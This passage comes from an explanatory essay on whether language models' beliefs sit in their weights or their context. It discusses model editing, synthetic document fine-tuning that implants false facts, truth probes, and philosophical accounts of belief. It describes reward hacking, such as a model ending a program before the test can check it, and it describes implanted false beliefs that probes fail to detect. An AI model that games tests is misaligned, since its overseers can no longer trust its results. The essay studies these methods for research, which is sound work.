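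On questions about chakras, the direction reversed, so that false answers, rather than true ones, now looked factual. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. On basic science questions, accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent, and the direction stayed much the same. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think role-play describes this better than a change of belief, since people don't usually change their minds each time they speak for the other side.

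A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the direction. If the model treated every false statement in its context as a supposition, the story should have had the same effect as the conversation. The model apparently represents explicit fiction differently from statements in its own voice, although those statements may still be a performance. The researchers read the activations after an answer was already in the text, so they can't tell whether these states caused the model's answers. In separate steering experiments, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

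Some information in the activations may have no effect on the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) builds on experiments in which a model chose the wrong pairing from its context even though a probe could read the correct one from its activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models encoded new meanings defined in the prompt but had trouble using them, even to predict the next token. The strongest reasoning models available at the time also could not reliably use new patterns.

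Under premise 1, a state that a probe can read but the model doesn't use is not belief-like, because it feeds no inference. These failures also limit premise 2, which holds that facts stated in the context feed inference. The RippleEdits and MQuAKE results support premise 2 for short statements about familiar relations, such as who holds an office or who is married to whom, but a prompt that defines something unfamiliar can leave a clear trace in the activations without changing what the model does.

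## Which edited facts survive challenge

People who believe something usually keep believing it when someone disagrees, unless they hear a good reason to change their minds. Tests of propagation don't measure whether an edited fact survives disagreement, so they can't show whether a model has accepted the fact or is only supposing it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, challenged edited models as well as asking them for consequences. They wanted to measure "belief depth", meaning how far an edited fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They used three measures:

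- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements.

### Three ways to implant a false fact

The researchers chose 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility. The cutoff is the date at which the model's training data ends.

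| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad government in Syria failed in December 2024 |

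For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, because a single sentence would leave too much open. If gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for instance, either the Earth's year has a different length or something else keeps it the same, and the description can specify which.

The researchers then implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the weights.

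The last method was synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, which researchers at Anthropic had described earlier in 2025. A language model lists kinds of document that might contain the false fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises thousands of them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on 40,000 such documents for each fact, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to mention the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

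AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because many claims in the descriptions have no short subject and object for it to edit. The researchers made many differently worded edits for each claim, but this did not consistently improve the results.

### Ovens, exoplanets and tuition fees

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. A model given the false fact that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to program a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one.

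Prompting and SDF did well on these tasks, though less well with egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The inverse-cube law even affected an SDF model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Some of these judgements are less clear than they sound. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how much universities in the north-eastern United States earn from courses that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model answered $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. Only the SDF and prompted models mentioned the invented effect. No one knows what the right figure would be in a world where the effect exists, so the judge had to rely on whether a model treated invented details as real. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so these results don't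 show that they can combine SDF facts with other facts without doing so.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts had generated them. When all the documents were paraphrases of the original description, the model answered direct questions about as well as it did with more varied documents, but it did much worse on indirect ones. Varied documents probably spell out more of a fact's consequences, so some of SDF's generality may come from stored answers.

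The rank of the weight change mattered less. The researchers normally trained rank-64 adapters, but rank-one adapters also worked after ten passes through the documents instead of one. ROME's update also has rank one, so low rank alone can't explain why its edits propagate badly. However, ROME changes only one matrix, while adapters usually change many.

### Self-scrutiny and debate

To test robustness, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

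Prompted facts often did not survive these challenges, whereas SDF facts mostly did, except for some of the egregious ones. In the Kansas example, voters had actually rejected the amendment. After the warning about false training, the prompted model gave the real result, but the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. In the debate, the SDF model supported the false result with invented details about rural turnout. The prompted model ended by calling its account "problematic", although it never quite said that the amendment had failed.

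Longer reasoning made little difference to SDF facts. The researchers had another model, Qwen3-32B, think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. They note that current training may not teach models to question their beliefs this way.

The same model could accept an edited fact in one task and reject it in another, as happened with the inverse-cube law. Under the real inverse-square law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. After SDF, the model used the inverse-cube formula to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing it, the model correctly identified the formula as false. The model had evidently kept some of its knowledge of the real law, and which law it used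 depended on the kind of question. Under a theory of fragmented belief, the model could count as believing both laws.

SDF facts also withstood argument much better than evidence. A staged web search that returned a full description of the real world substantially reduced belief in the implanted facts. But models seem to yield to such evidence whether it is true or false. For most kinds of fact, a search that returned the false description had a comparable effect on the unedited model's belief in the true facts.

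### Truth probes

If a model only acts as though a fact were true, its activations might still mark the fact as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about people, companies and other real things, then applied it to the implanted facts. They counted an edit as successful only when the probe classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false.

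Both prompted and SDF facts usually passed, except for the most egregious ones. On this measure, a prompt changes more than the model's choice of words. But when the researchers repeated the warning about false training, the readings fell further for prompted facts than for SDF facts, consistent with the models' answers.

A standard probe is trained to separate ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, so it could miss a difference peculiar to implanted facts. The researchers therefore implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they hadn't edited. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because half the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts had come from synthetic documents.

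This stricter probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all five SDF events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish these eight events from real knowledge. The events after the cutoff are the easiest to implant because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them and often found them plausible before any editing.

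The model may believe a fact even if the probe can pick it out. The probe relied partly on features for false statements and for hypothetical scenarios, but also on features for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' style.

### Prompts and weights change places

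In the 2023 comparisons, facts in the prompt did better than facts edited into the weights. But SDF, which changes the weights, matched prompting on indirect tasks and beat it under challenge, while AlphaEdit did badly on both. Since the best and worst of these methods both put the fact in the weights, where a fact is stored can't determine how much it behaves like a belief.

This undermines premise 3, that models do not draw inferences from facts edited into their weights, if "edited" covers SDF as well as ROME and its successors. SDF models applied the new facts to problems several steps removed from anything the prompt mentioned. Premise 1 requires only that models use belief-like states in inference, so a defender could set aside the results on whether those states resist argument. Prompting and SDF would then perform about equally, but the argument needs prompting to do better.

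SDF models may also be only playing along. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that facts implanted by SDF are as open to worries about role-play as any other apparent belief of a model, and no easier to check. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. In situations where acting on the false fact would cause real harm, it also dropped the fact far more often than the SDF model did, for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. This is some evidence that SDF produces more than a supposition, at least for plausible facts.

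### One prompt against 40,000 documents

The comparison between prompting and SDF is unequal because one model was given a single prompt, while the other was trained on 20 million tokens of apparently independent reports with supporting detail. A person who had heard a claim once would probably also give it up sooner than a person who had read about it in thousands of articles.

A simple calculation shows why giving it up might be rational. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after someone asserts it are:

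new odds = old odds × P(assertion | claim true) / P(assertion | claim false)

Suppose an assertion in a prompt is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the model's training put the odds on a plausible event at 1 to 20, the assertion makes them even. If training put the odds on an inverse-cube law at 1 to 1,000,000, the assertion raises them only to 1 to 50,000. A model that repeats the inverse-cube law because its instructions say so, but rejects it when told to say what it really believes, may be right to do both.

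The wording of the challenge adds to the difficulty. A prompted model that is told to ignore what it was taught and reason from first principles has good reason to drop its earlier instructions. The SDF model gets the same warning, which is true in its case, but it has no separate text to set aside. It may keep the false belief partly because it can't tell which of its beliefs the warning is about. Keeping a false belief after such a warning would not be a sign of good judgement in a person.

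The prompt was also a weak way of presenting the fact. When Slocum and colleagues put the same descriptions into the context in different ways, a system prompt had the least effect and a simulated web search had the most. They also tried a longer prompt with 20 sample exchanges, eight of which agreed with the false fact, but it was still less effective than SDF.

However, giving both methods equal evidence would hardly help facts edited into the weights. SDF usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before models reliably agreed with the false fact, whereas one prompt was enough to produce answers that fitted it. When Lampinen and colleagues gave a model similar material in its context and in training, it inferred more from the material in context. It remains unclear how well a fact would survive a debate if the model had thousands of supporting documents in its context.

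The model may also not be weighing the documents as evidence. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no difference. A careful reader would see that all 40,000 documents came from one source that admitted making them up, and would give them no weight. Training seems to work more like repetition, which fits Hofweber and colleagues' point that when someone edits a model's weights, the model hasn't considered any evidence.

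Framing did matter in one case. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend the fact was true. When they removed that prompt for the test, the model no longer believed the fact. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

### Training a model to trust its prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used only a short statement in the prompt as evidence and changed how the model treats it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, placing a special field before each document that stated its fact. They then put a fact the model had never seen in that field and questioned the model as usual.

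An answer counted as showing belief if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9 per cent of the original model's answers met this criterion, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The trained model also used new facts to work out causal implications and make rough estimates nearly as often as models that had undergone SDF on those facts, except when the facts concerned events after its cutoff. It tended to attribute those events to the prompt, perhaps because it knew nothing else about them.

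The low score for the original model exaggerates the change, because an answer that cites its source, for example with "According to the briefing", may well still express belief. In a smaller test, 30 per cent of the original model's answers went along with the prompted fact, but only 8 per cent did so without mentioning the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked at activations, using a method that translates them into words the model is inclined to produce. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, the method often produced words such as "false" and "wrong". It rarely did so for the trained model, and the words it produced for false facts resembled those for true ones.

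When asked whether it was sure and then told that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model kept to the prompted fact more often than the original model but less often than SDF models, which were trained on the fact itself. Further training, which rewarded answers that used the fact without citing the prompt, made the model keep to it somewhat more often. This training may also have taught the model to hide that the fact came from the prompt, so its other scores after that stage are harder to trust.

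The unequal-evidence objection is therefore correct that prompted facts need not be as fragile as they were in Slocum and colleagues' tests. How firmly a model holds a prompted fact depends on how its weights have been trained to handle prompts. But even after training on thousands of examples, a gap remained under push-back.

### Basic facts under the same pressure

Judging whether a model gives up a prompted fact too easily requires knowing how firmly it holds unedited ones. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged five of the safest facts they could find, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so a believer normally keeps it even when they can't answer an argument against it.

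Each model faced 20 challenges in one conversation, none of which offered any evidence about the fact itself. In some, the challenger appealed to friendship and trust. In others, the challenger pressed the model to admit that it couldn't verify its training data, then argued that it therefore couldn't know the Earth was round. A model failed if it accepted the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

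Every model available in October 2025 failed, typically within three to eight turns. Models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often recognized the appeals to friendship as a tactic and refused to continue, but they too eventually gave in to arguments about the limits of their knowledge. None kept the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

The standard was strict, since one failure in five runs counted against a model, and suspending judgement is a much smaller lapse than declaring the Earth flat. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people with the same script, and newer models may do better. Still, the models could be talked out of facts they had learned in training, so if belief required withstanding every kind of pressure, they would not have believed that 2 + 2 = 4.

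Models' opinions shift even without scripted adversarial prompts. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2 per cent after it read texts from the opposing side. In tasks where the choice of tool reflected a belief, the models' choices changed along with their statements.

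These shifts can be read as support for either side. They show that a context can change what guides a model's behaviour, as the original argument holds. But the weights did not change, so a new conversation would start from the old opinions. Many of the questions were also matters of judgement, and a person might reasonably reconsider their answers after a long discussion.

### Bringing back the old fact

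A prompted edit leaves the old fact in the weights, so deleting the prompt brings it back. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, brought it back with the edit still in place. They made in-context edits with IKE and inserted a few trained non-word tokens, like those that later replaced IKE's worked examples, between the edit and the question. Training adjusts the tokens to minimise:

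KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

P_o is the model's output when it is given only the question. P_r is its output when the edit and the special tokens come before the question, and P_n is its output with the tokens but no edit. Reducing the first term makes the model answer as if it had never read the edit, while reducing the second stops the tokens from changing answers when there is no edit to undo.

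The nonsense tokens restored more than 80 per cent of the original answers in several models. Even without them, GPT-J's original first choice was still among its ten most probable tokens after more than 60 per cent of edits. Because the nonsense tokens contain no evidence for the original answers, their effect suggests that the edits hadn't really changed the models' beliefs.

Edits to the weights can be this shallow too. Holmov and colleagues' mask brought back most of the old answers after ROME and MEMIT edits, and the SDF model that could still recognise the inverse-cube law as false had kept something of the old fact. But special tokens and masks are unlike any argument a model would meet in conversation. They show that the old fact is still available, but the new one could still guide the model's answers when no such token or mask is used.

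### Neighbouring beliefs after SDF

If SDF changes a belief, it should also change the model's confidence in related claims. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests this with truth probes on two small Llama 3 models, using three of the more absurd facts. The table shows how far each probe's average probability of truth moved after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Related claims are those the false fact makes more likely, and negated claims are their opposites.

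| False fact | Model | Fact itself | Related claims | Negated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking instructions | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong baking instructions | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| A new dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

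In the smaller model, related claims always moved in the expected direction, but so did some unrelated claims, which should not have moved. The larger model left unrelated claims alone, but related claims clearly moved as expected only for arithmetic. These results are much patchier than those of Slocum and colleagues for generality. Their model was far larger and could write out its reasoning, whereas a probe reads the activations for a single statement. The related claims here were also only loosely connected to the facts. For example, someone who learns of a new dwarf planet may reasonably doubt that schools have already changed their science lessons.

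The same experiments suggest that SDF can make a model generally worse at separating truth from falsehood. In the 8B model, the average gap between the probe's readings for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on correct mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause. Sutradhar and Roger also found that after SDF on a single fact, models lost some of their ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. An SDF model may therefore defend a false fact partly because it has become worse at recognising fiction.

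The effects of SDF don't always carry over to behaviour either. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the opinions models expressed when asked directly about those subjects, but not how they handled practical tasks or loosely related questions. Training on conversations in which a speaker expressed political views did change how models handled a practical task.

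The effects of training can also spread in the other direction, from the consequences of a belief to the belief itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten models trained only on brief reactions that someone with a certain belief about themselves might have, such as that they are incapable. On a questionnaire developed by clinicians, kinds of answers not covered in training moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. This is a change of character more than of a single fact, but it shows that the effects of changing a model's weights can spread in ways that a theory of human belief predicts.

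### Learning from later experience

Beliefs also affect what people learn from later experience. Someone who thinks a rule is only a game will draw a different lesson from breaking it than someone who takes it seriously. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether facts implanted by SDF likewise affect what a model learns later.

The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by ending a program before the test can check it. Models that learn to do this often behave badly in unrelated situations too. Earlier research had found that telling the model in its training prompts that such exploits are acceptable can keep the bad behavior from spreading.

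Jose and Stastny tried to give Llama 3.3 70B the same idea through SDF, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The belief was deep according to tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The model applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own exploits. Jose and Stastny then trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, without the helpful prompt.

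The implanted belief did not reduce misbehaviour. On an average of several measures of misbehaviour, SDF models scored 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, while models that had learned to reward hack without any documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Models without SDF that had the prompt in place during training scored about as low as models that had never learned to reward hack.

A sentence in the context therefore succeeded where training on 56,000 documents had failed, even though the trained-in belief had passed the tests of belief depth. The two methods weren't quite equivalent, because the prompt was present when the model cheated and stated that cheating was allowed in that case. The belief was also closer to a value judgement than to a fact. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed mainly because they didn't override the model's existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.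 When they used SDF to link reward hacking to particular ethical views, which the model didn't already associate with it, models that later learned to cheat took on those views.

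## What it could mean for a belief to be somewhere

Whether a belief is in a model's weights or in its context depends partly on what it means for a belief to have a location. The argument from propagation assumes that a belief is wherever the information used in an inference comes from. Philosophers who study belief have other answers, and what the editing results establish depends on which answer is right.

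### Stored in the weights, active in the activations

Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this a stored or dispositional belief. It becomes occurrent when the person thinks of it, for instance to answer a quiz question. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the distinction to language models. A model's stored representations would be in its weights, and its occurrent ones in the activations that a prompt produces.

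A language model computes nothing without a prompt, and its activations, like thoughts, come and go with the task. Its weights remain between prompts, and they contain whatever enables it to answer "Paris" when asked the relevant question.

If stored beliefs are in the weights, we should still expect inference to run on activations, because a stored belief has to become active before it can be used in reasoning. On this view, the editing experiments compare a fact that the prompt has already made active with one that the model must first recall. ROME's failures would show that it stores a fact poorly, so that the model can recite it but can't easily reason from it. Facts learned in ordinary training could still be stored beliefs.

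Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument that could support the view that a model's beliefs are only in its context. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that people ought to revise their beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. It follows that a state no evidence could change is not a belief. Evidence from a user changes a deployed model's activations but not its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on Helton's premises, a model might therefore have occurrent beliefs but no stored ones. The representations in its weights could still guide inference, but they would not be subject to rational obligations.

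A fact in the weights could inform every relevant inference and still fail Helton's test, which requires beliefs to respond to evidence. A defender of stored beliefs could reply that evidence does reach the weights during training. But the kind of training Slocum and colleagues used changes the weights without responding to evidence in the way Helton requires. When they labelled their training documents as false, the labels hardly affected what the model came to believe, except for the most implausible facts.

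The division between weights and activations is hard to apply within a single conversation. Suppose a prompt begins by stating that Sunak is Prime Minister, and the user then spends an hour asking about recipes. The fact about Sunak is not in the weights, so on this account it is not stored. But it plays no part in the discussion of recipes, so it seems odd to call it occurrent. While the conversation lasts, the software keeps the key and value vectors for the sentence about Sunak in a cache, where attention can use them if the subject comes up again, so these activations work as a memory.

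### The conversation as the believer

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" rather than to a model. He uses these terms to leave open whether these are beliefs in the full sense. He thinks this agent is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his reasons for rejecting the other candidates. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. He rejects a piece of hardware because several servers may take turns processing one conversation while each also handles many others.

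If Chalmers is right, a prompted fact is something one believer has been told, while a weight edit changes what every later believer starts with. The prompted fact and the edited fact could both be beliefs, just as a person can believe things learned this morning and things learned in childhood.

Testers normally ask each question in a fresh prompt. If a weight-edited model names Sunak in reply to one prompt and Carrie Johnson in reply to another, then two believers, one in each conversation, have disagreed, and neither has necessarily contradicted itself. To test whether one believer contradicts itself, a tester would have to ask both questions in the same conversation. The model would then have its first answer in context when it gave the second, which makes the test more like in-context editing. The existing scores would still show that ROME gives new conversations a poor starting point,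 but not that the believers in those conversations have no beliefs in the weights.

It is hard to say what, if anything, unites the steps of a conversation into one believer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing does, because each step may run in a different data centre and only the transcript connects one step to the next. He calls the companion that seems to persist through the conversation an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more information between steps than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

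Some of this information is about what the model will write next. When Claude was asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the second line, which ended in that word. If a different model took over after that line's first words, "His hunger", it would have to build its own activations from the transcript and might plan another ending. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably brings a new mind, whereas Chalmers counts the whole thread as one mind.

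In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that a chatbot's character emerges in the conversation between a user and one or more models, and that the context records the character's mental states. They rely on a view associated with Daniel Dennett, that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the most efficient way to predict what it does. They argue that characters plausibly have minds if this view is true, but they don't argue for the view itself.

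Keeling and Street use two comparisons to explain why they think chatbot characters count as having beliefs. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, but attributing beliefs to the ball doesn't help anyone predict its movements. A chatbot character responds to its users, so two users can both test a prediction about it. A character in a game of Dungeons & Dragons also responds, but the player's own mind explains everything the character does. Keeling and Street argue that no comparable player controls a chatbot character, because the underlying model has no unified psychology of its own.

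On their account, a multi-hop question is another test of a prediction. If a character says that Sunak is Prime Minister but names Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife, an observer might stop attributing the first belief to the character or attribute a mistaken one about Sunak's marriage. Neither choice depends on whether the fact about Sunak came from the prompt or the weights. But the transcript alone isn't enough to determine what the character believes, because it may also contain the user's opinions, quoted falsehoods and the premises of a story, and which of these the character accepts depends on how the model processes them.

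### Dispositions without a location

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), treats believing as having the right pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there when they want a beer, and to say "yes" when asked if there is any. If they learn that Jennifer is in the kitchen, they will tend to conclude that there is beer near her. They will also tend to feel surprise if the fridge is empty.

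On this account, asking where a belief is resembles asking where someone's punctuality is. Something in their brain makes them punctual, but no part of the brain is their punctuality. Schwitzgebel has suggested a similar notion of belief for language models, which leaves out experiences such as surprise. To believe a fact in this sense, a model would have to state it consistently when asked, rarely deny it, and use it and its obvious consequences where relevant.

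If a belief is a pattern of dispositions, the propagation results are direct evidence of how far a model believes an edited fact. A model that names Sunak as Prime Minister but can't name the Prime Minister's wife fits part of the pattern, and there need not be a further question of whether it really believes that Sunak is Prime Minister. In the 2023 comparisons, a prompted model usually came closer to the full pattern than one edited with ROME. But the two are different systems with different dispositions, so comparing them can't show where either one's beliefs are.

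This account is attractive because researchers can apply it without deciphering a network, but its critics think this makes it too shallow. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine might be disposed to reply as a person would, but Block denied that it would be intelligent. An edited model raises the same worry if it has stored a list of the new fact's consequences instead of working them out. A dispositionalist can answer that unexpected questions would show the difference.

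A more practical difficulty is that a small change in wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a model's dispositions vary that much with the prompt, the model as a whole may have no steady pattern that could count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might instead produce a separate agent, which leads back to something like Chalmers's view.

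### Whatever fills the role

David Lewis kept the idea that a typical pattern of causes and effects defines belief, but identified the belief with the inner state that has those causes and effects. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he used the analogy of a detective who explains a murder by describing what X, Y and Z did. The listeners understand the story before they know who X, Y and Z are. They later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the description, so they are the culprits.

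The method comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One writes down a theory of how mental states work, replaces the name of each state with a variable, and says that something fits:

∃x ∃y T(x, y)

In the running example, let x be the belief that Sunak is Prime Minister and y the belief that he is married to Akshata Murty. T might include the claims that reliable news of the appointment tends to cause x, that x tends to produce the answer "Sunak", and that x and y together tend to produce the answer "Murty". A full theory would contain far more. The two beliefs are whichever pair of states makes T true.

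Nothing requires x to be in one place. The effect of a prompted fact on an MLP layer depends on both the context and the layer's weights, so a state that fills the role might include both. For a fact recalled without help from the prompt, the state might include both the weights and the activations they produce, because the fact affects the answer only through those activations.

On Lewis's account, ROME's failures show that the edit has created a state that produces the right answer to a direct question but does not fill the whole role. The prompt's successes show that something fills more of the role, but they don't identify it. To identify it, researchers have to change a candidate state and observe the effects. The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku did this by directly replacing the intermediate state for Texas with one for California, so it is better evidence about where a belief is than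 any propagation score.

However, a single fact may have no separate part of the system that stores it. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made this point about neural networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small network to judge 16 propositions true or false, then trained another on the same 16 and one more. They could find no part of either network that stored one proposition and not the others. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them.

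ROME changes one matrix and can change one fact while leaving most others alone, so it may look like a counterexample. But the 2023 experiments on causal tracing showed that an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing doesn't locate the fact. A functionalist can also reply that the role belongs to a whole system of beliefs, as on the map theory. There would then be no separate answer to the question of where the belief about Sunak is.

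### Consequences not yet drawn

All these accounts have to address consequences that a believer has never considered. Almost everyone would agree at once that 7,318 is greater than 12, though few people have ever thought about it. One could say that they believed it tacitly all along, since it follows so quickly from things they had stored.

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi cautioned against treating a disposition to believe something as a belief already held. A belief someone already has only needs to be retrieved, whereas someone merely disposed to believe something has to form the belief when the question comes up. By this standard, a person could know that Sunak is Prime Minister and that he is married to Murty, but not yet have a belief about who the Prime Minister's wife is.

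Tests of whether an edit carries over to a fact's consequences measure different things depending on whether the model can write out its steps. A model that has to answer at once must either have the consequence stored or work it out in a single pass through its layers. If it can write out its steps, the test is closer to measuring a disposition to believe. Models were much better at combining stored facts when they could write out their steps, so some failures on immediate questions may be failures to form a further belief rather than evidence that the model lacked the beliefs it needed to form it.

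Under Audi's distinction, a missing answer is easier to excuse than a wrong one, because a model that names Carrie Johnson has not simply failed to consider the question. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, old answers like this made up a larger share of the failures with ROME than with the prompt. Under the same distinction, some propagation training seems to demand more than belief requires, because it aims to store conclusions that an ordinary believer would only be ready to draw.

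### Available for one task and not another

A believer may also have information but be unable to access it for a particular purpose. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), give the example of someone trying to think of an English word that ends in "mt". The person may be stuck, yet immediately agree that "dreamt" is such a word. A single list of the person's beliefs would not predict both responses. Elga and Rayo instead describe a mind by what information is available to it for each purpose.

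For a model edited to say that Sunak is Prime Minister, such a description might begin like this:

| Task | Answer available |
|---|---|
| Complete "The Prime Minister is" | Rishi Sunak |
| Name the Prime Minister's wife at once | Carrie Johnson |
| Name her after writing out the steps | Akshata Murty |

The reversal curse fits this picture well, since a person can also get from "dreamt" to its last two letters but not from those letters to the word. The SDF model that used an inverse-cube law of gravity in calculations but rejected it in critiques fits too.

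If beliefs can be fragmented in this way, propagation scores show how many tasks an edited fact is available for. A fact added by ROME is available for few tasks and one added by SDF for many, but a limited range doesn't prove that there is no belief. This view could be made to fit any result, however. If every question had its own entry, the table would only list the model's answers, and the word "belief" would explain nothing. The description is useful only if it is shorter than that list, with the same information guiding the answers to many different questions.

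### When the right answer is undetermined

Some failures may come from ambiguity in the edit rather than a flaw in the model. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it is often unclear what else should change after an edit. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both are from a third country. If it learns that the British Prime Minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't specify where the Prime Minister lives instead. An edit that the moon is made of cheese would leave open whether the samples the Apollo astronauts brought back, which they described as rock, were actually cheese.

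Philosophers have long debated such cases. Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but people can't always agree on which that is. What a model should conclude also depends on its other beliefs, which testers rarely check. An edit also usually comes without a source or evidence. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so, and might decide that the speaker meant a different tower.

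Even a claim that seems unrelated can be affected. In 2021, Hase and other co-authors treated the claim that a viper is venomous as neutral. According to the 2024 paper, however, learning whether an animal is a vertebrate should change one's confidence that it is venomous, though it is hard to say by how much.

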